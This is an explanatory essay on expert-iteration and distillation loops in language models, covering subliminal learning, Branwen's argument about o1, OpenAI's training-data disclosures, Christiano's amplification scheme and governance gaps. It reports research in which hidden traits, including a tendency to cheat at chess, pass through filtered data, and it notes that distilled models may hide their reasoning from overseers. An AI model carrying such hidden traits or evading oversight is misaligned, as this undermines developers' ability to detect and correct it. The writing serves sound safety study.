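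The design is common in expert iteration, however. STaR's rationalization removes its hints before training, and any loop that uses a special prompt to get better answers and then drops it does something similar. Azarbal later used the effect as a remedy, called recontextualization. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. The good behaviour should then carry over even without a prompt that encourages it.

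A careful reader could have found the suspicious reasoning in that experiment's data, but a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. As Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model instructed to love owls wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed any that referred to the trait. After training on the remaining sequences, another copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

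Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary sentences. They told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase statements about other subjects, then used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a copy of the first model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was large for only two of the five animals they tried.

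Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a model to count letters in text, had it answer unrelated questions, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. The copy's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while training on the original model's answers did not have this effect. In another experiment, they steered a model towards cheating in a chess program and had it generate number sequences. A copy trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

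Most expert iteration loops train on sampled text, which carries less information than the teacher's token probabilities. In the chess experiment, the copy learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each step. The letter-counting experiment used ordinary text, which is closer to expert iteration. On a harder task, predicting the output of a small random neural network, the copy learned part of the skill from the probabilities but only the answer format from the text.

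Subliminal learning may also depend on how the model is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or vanished when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their student models, so it's unclear from their results whether training all the weights would pass on the same traits. The same doubt applies to the owl and dolphin results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

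A shared starting model seems to matter too. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass from an OLMo model to a Qwen model. In expert iteration, the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it nearly always have the same base. This often adds little risk, because the learner is a further-trained version of the model that wrote the data and already has its traits. The risk is greater in loops like ReST-EM, which restart from the original model each round partly to undo unwanted changes, because some of those changes could return through the data.

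Tools for detecting subliminal transfer are beginning to appear. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed through data from all eight new tasks tested. It also describes a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming task performance. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, since inspecting the data may reveal nothing.

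## Using each model to make data for the next

Most of the loops described so far improved one model at one kind of task. A company that releases a new general model every few months could also run the loop across generations, with each model searching for answers that the next one learns to give directly. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in January 2025 that OpenAI was already doing this. Paul Christiano, the researcher who commented on Jones's Hex results, had described a similar loop in 2017 as a way to keep an AI system acting as its human overseer would want, even after it became more capable than the overseer.

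### Branwen's argument about o1

OpenAI's o1 and o3, announced in late 2024, reason at length before they answer, which makes them expensive to run. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on a benchmark of visual puzzles. It argued that such costs would reduce some risks, because developers couldn't afford to run huge numbers of copies of a new model straight away. Branwen replied that "much of the point of a model like o1" was to produce training data for its successor. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the comment.

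1. A model that searches well, even for a fairly short time, can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger.
2. When a search finds a right answer, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version.
3. Search alone raises performance quickly and then levels off, so further progress needs a better model to guide the search.
4. A company therefore gains more by spending its computation on the next model than by selling expensive answers.

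If this is right, outsiders may never see the strongest intermediate models, only small, cheap models distilled from them. Branwen also expected each round of training to lower the cost of a given level of ability, so that an answer costing 1,000 times the usual amount might later cost 100 times, then 10 times, then no more than usual. That would remove the safety benefit hoped for in the post.

The next model can differ from the last in size or design. Branwen pointed out later in the thread that any new network can learn from the current expert, and that a fresh one may avoid biases the old one has picked up.

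The first premise holds up best in games, where search added about 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. For language models, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate that ten times as much inference helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together, so a model 100 times larger takes roughly 10,000 times the pretraining compute. By the cited estimate, the smaller model would need at least 10,000 times as much inference to match it, which is far more than a short search. But the loop needs only a search that finds better answers than the model gives directly, and the earlier cases show that this is often possible.

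Cleaning up the answers can remove dead ends that the next model may need to see if it is supposed to search for itself. Gandhi and colleagues found that a model solved more puzzles when its training texts included dead ends. In the thread, Branwen advised accepting any route to a right answer at first, because right answers to hard problems are rare, and demanding shorter or stricter solutions only once the loop is working.

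He supported the third premise with Jones's Hex curves and the history of chess. He argued that if search were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s.

The fourth premise is a guess about what a company wants. Part of Branwen's evidence was the unusual optimism of OpenAI staff on social media. Another reader objected that the people behind some of the most excited accounts had never shown that they worked there. Branwen then listed the people he meant, several of whom did work at OpenAI. He also admitted he was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1, when it could have kept the computation for training.

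### Where the feedback would come from

Branwen did not think OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), or was about to. He wrote that until the gains carried over to very different tasks, o1-style training might be a trick that raises benchmark scores once. He expected it to level off in most fields because they have no clear test of success like the rules that decide who wins at Go. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't judge whether a theorem was worth proving. He couldn't tell whether OpenAI was wrong to be so confident or knew something he didn't. One reader replied that the company was probably wrong about how far the method would generalize, but that mastering mathematics and code alone would still be a huge advance.

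Another reader raised the same point, asking how a developer could tell whether a longer search had produced a better summary of a book, or a better proof in ordinary English. A second reader proposed scoring a summary by how well a model could reconstruct the book from it. This check is usable, but it favors summaries that include more detail, and a good summary leaves most of the detail out. The second reader also suggested having models build simulators, which are hard to write but easy to test against what they simulate.

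Someone also mentioned rStar-Math's step scorer. The first reader replied that the scorer is itself a model, so the system still needs an outside source of truth. In rStar-Math, that source was a set of known answers. The reader suspected that OpenAI's method also depended on people writing questions and answers, and would therefore be limited to problems people could annotate.

AlphaProof is a counterexample to that limit, because Lean can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before. The objection is much stronger where no such checker exists. Song and colleagues found that the benefit of a model judging its own answers almost disappeared within two or three rounds. In some fields, a reliable check exists but is too slow. In laboratory biology, for example, hundreds of predictions a day are of little use if testing each one takes months.

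### What laboratories have disclosed

Companies published little about this in 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes OpenAI and Google for saying very little about the training data of GPT-5 and Gemini 3. According to Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, a summary of an interview with Mark Chen of OpenAI, the company was turning to high-quality data written by models, especially for coding.

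A California law, AB 2013, began requiring more disclosure in January 2026. Its text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, requires developers to disclose whether they use synthetic data (data generated by AI), but lets them choose whether to explain what it is for. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI states that it uses synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), describes OpenAI's disclosure as short and Anthropic's as more structured, and expects other developers to follow their example.

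The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of each general model's training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official template has a section on synthetic data, where providers are asked to name the models that produced it. OpenAI has answered in three summaries from 2026: *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*.

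| New model | Released in the EU | Earlier models named as sources of data | Date of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 family | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 29 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 2 September 2026 |

OpenAI used its o-series reasoning models to make training data for a later general model, as Branwen had supposed. It also says that none of the three new models is a modified version of an earlier one, which fits his point about training a new network on the old expert's output. Specialized internal models and other companies' models supplied more data, which may have been used for purposes including reasoning and coding.

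The rest is still inference. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of this data it used, whether the earlier models searched for their answers, or whether a verifier filtered them. A model can also make synthetic data by translating or rephrasing existing documents, which is not expert iteration. The summaries don't cover o3, the model Branwen was writing about, and Ord mentions only reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on many runs of o1. DeepSeek's account of R1 is much more explicit about reusing accepted answers, but it describes stages in building one model.

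Other companies' summaries are often no clearer. Most of those that the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin graded in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) got a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness. The lab built on a peer-reviewed method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). It complained of ambiguous wording, including on synthetic data, and of single documents that cover several different models, as Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) does for the Gemini 3 Pro family. It found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

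### Iterated distillation and amplification

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) started from the problem that nobody knows how to write a reward function that captures everything people care about. A developer can instead train a system to imitate people or please human judges, but this fails when a task is too complicated for a person to do or judge. Christiano suggested borrowing AlphaGo Zero's loop and replacing the tree search with a process that a person directs.

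"Amplification" means giving a person several copies of the current model as assistants, and "distillation" means training a new model to answer directly as the person and copies would together. For example, suppose the question is whether a town should build a flood wall. The person asks one copy what the wall would cost, another how often the river floods, and a third how much damage a flood does, then weighs the answers. The next model learns to answer the flood-wall question in one step. In the following round, the person can work on flood policy for a whole region, asking a single copy about each town's wall.

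*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the amplified system as Amp(M), a human with access to model M, and defines the simplest version of the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). A little arithmetic shows how fast the team could grow. Say the person always consults two copies, and the model at the start is useless. The first trained model then imitates one person working alone. The second imitates a person with two such assistants, which makes three people's work, and the third imitates seven. After n rounds of perfect imitation, the model does the work of

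2ⁿ − 1

people, or 1,023 after ten rounds. In practice imitation is imperfect, and a thousand people working on small pieces may be no match for one expert on some questions.

The intended guarantee is an argument by induction. If the first model is aligned, amplifying an aligned model always gives an aligned system, and distilling an aligned system always gives an aligned model, then every later model is aligned too. Christiano accepted that tree search would fail the second condition in the real world, where it would pursue some simple goal too hard, but he hoped that letting an aligned model "think longer" would meet it. The policy-improvement theorem behind AlphaGo Zero also connects each round to the next, but its condition is an inequality between expected results. Nobody has a comparable formula for alignment, so the guarantee depends on the judgement that each step preserves alignment.

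Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe their method, amplification, as closely related to expert iteration, "except that it uses no external reward function". OpenAI explained on its website that expert iteration strengthens a training signal that already exists, such as who won the game, whereas amplification has to build the signal from small tasks that people can handle. In the 2018 experiments, amplification learned complex behaviours efficiently, but the tasks were algorithmic. These results support the claim that the loop can learn, but they do not test the claim about alignment.

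### Whether alignment would survive the loop

Small errors could add up over rounds. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be about 37%. Errors can also build up inside a single answer. If an answer depends on 1,023 pieces of work, each 99% likely to be right, and any mistake spoils the result, the answer will be right about once in 30,000 tries.

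These figures apply only if nobody catches a mistake. The person could ask several copies the same question in different ways and compare the answers. That would help a lot if the copies made different mistakes, but copies of one model will often make the same mistake.

In Go, every game has a winner, and this outside result corrects the loop. A reader of Christiano's post raised this difference from amplification, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. This difference was part of his reason for running experiments. Another reader suggested that amplification also has some grounding, since at the lowest level the person must answer with no model to consult.

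Some tasks may not divide into parts. A mathematician may need to hold a whole problem in mind to see the idea that solves it, and assistants who each see one piece might never find it. The method assumes that at least some people, with enough time and assistants, could get arbitrarily far by delegating. One reply is that amplification doesn't have to split the question. Christiano also describes a model that repeatedly updates a shared workspace, so that each call continues from where the last one stopped.

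*Machine Learning Projects for IDA* proposes testing whether models can learn to divide problems well. The test would compare models that learn to decompose high-school mathematics problems with models trained in the ordinary way. The experiments on combining skills give some reason for caution, since several models that could do every part of a problem still failed to solve all of it.

Distillation is probably the hardest step. Training makes the new model match the team's answers on the training questions, but a model with different aims could give the same answers and behave differently elsewhere. KataGo learned from an excellent expert and still misjudged a kind of position that its training games rarely contained. A model can also pick up traits from filtered data that looks harmless.

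Supporters of the method point to research on worst-case behaviour, which includes searching for inputs that make the model fail, verifying its properties mathematically and inspecting its internal workings. *An overview of 11 proposals* adds oversight during training, in which the amplified system examines the model whenever the training target changes. This should make the overseer more capable than the model it checks. But if both share a blind spot, the extra capability may not reveal it. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to a newly trained attacker after nine rounds of attack and defence.

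These precautions could also make an aligned system too slow to build. One reader of Christiano's post guessed that there was a 10% chance it would take no more than five times as long as an unrestricted system, and a 60% chance it would take no more than 100 times as long. The reader therefore expected that governments would have to restrain less careful developers. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, giving the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually producing safe agents as good as the best trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. These estimates are all personal judgements, and the reader's apply to a narrower version of the method.

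The loops that companies have described since then resemble Christiano's in form but generally leave out the person. R1, for example, learned to reason mostly from a program that checked its final answers. Christiano had wanted to avoid external rewards like this one, so R1's success is not evidence that his loop preserves alignment.

### What it would mean for governance

Ord distinguishes inference a company uses to answer its customers from inference it uses to train the next model. When answers to customers need a lot of inference, the company can run fewer copies of the model at once, and stolen model weights are worth less because the thief still has to pay for the computation. Distillation largely removes both effects, because the next model gives the better answers with an ordinary amount of inference.

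In Ord's milder scenario, companies use long searches to write proofs, programs and even essays, then add the best to the pretraining data for a new model. He thinks this would mainly let them resume the growth in pretraining that a shortage of good text had slowed. In the stronger scenario, they repeat amplification and distillation many times. Ord says this is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities, and thinks it could bring AGI sooner.

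How much sooner depends on the length of a round. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, which Ord calculates was about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. At one round a month, the same number would take 97 years. This isn't a forecast, since a round of training a general model might achieve far more than a round of Go. But releasing a new model every few months is much slower than AlphaGo Zero's pace, so a rapid rise would need many short rounds inside the company.

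Ord is unsure whether this would work at all. Distillation might level off, or each round might need a larger model or years of engineering. The method might also work only in fields such as mathematics and code. One reason for his doubt in October 2025 was that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with language models. OpenAI's later summaries show that its models supply data for their successors, but they don't show that this has sped up progress.

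Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Heavy inference at deployment can get around such rules. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might, with 10,000 times as much inference, perform like one trained with 10^27. Inference during training is less of a problem because, as Ord reads the EU rules, it counts towards the total. But the total has to include the teacher model's compute. DeepSeek's small Qwen models needed little training of their own because they learned from answers that a much larger model had already used compute to find.

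Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of what a model can do when given a large inference budget. The EU's law would allow this, but California's would have to be changed first.

Ord thinks a more serious gap is that the EU threshold triggers oversight only when a company puts a model on the market. A company could improve its best model through many rounds without anyone outside knowing. Governments couldn't tell whether progress was speeding up, and the public would have no chance to adjust before the release. The new training summaries don't close this gap. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are dated months after those models came out, and a model that stays inside the company needs no summary. Ord recommends making companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them soon. He adds that this problem may be a reason to regulate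 each company as a whole instead of each model.

Distillation could also hide reasoning from the developers themselves. The LessWrong post that Branwen answered had described long written reasoning as a good thing because people can read it and check it for signs of trouble. A successor that gives the answer directly leaves no such text. Its developers may still have the earlier model's reasoning, but that wouldn't show how the new model reached its answer.
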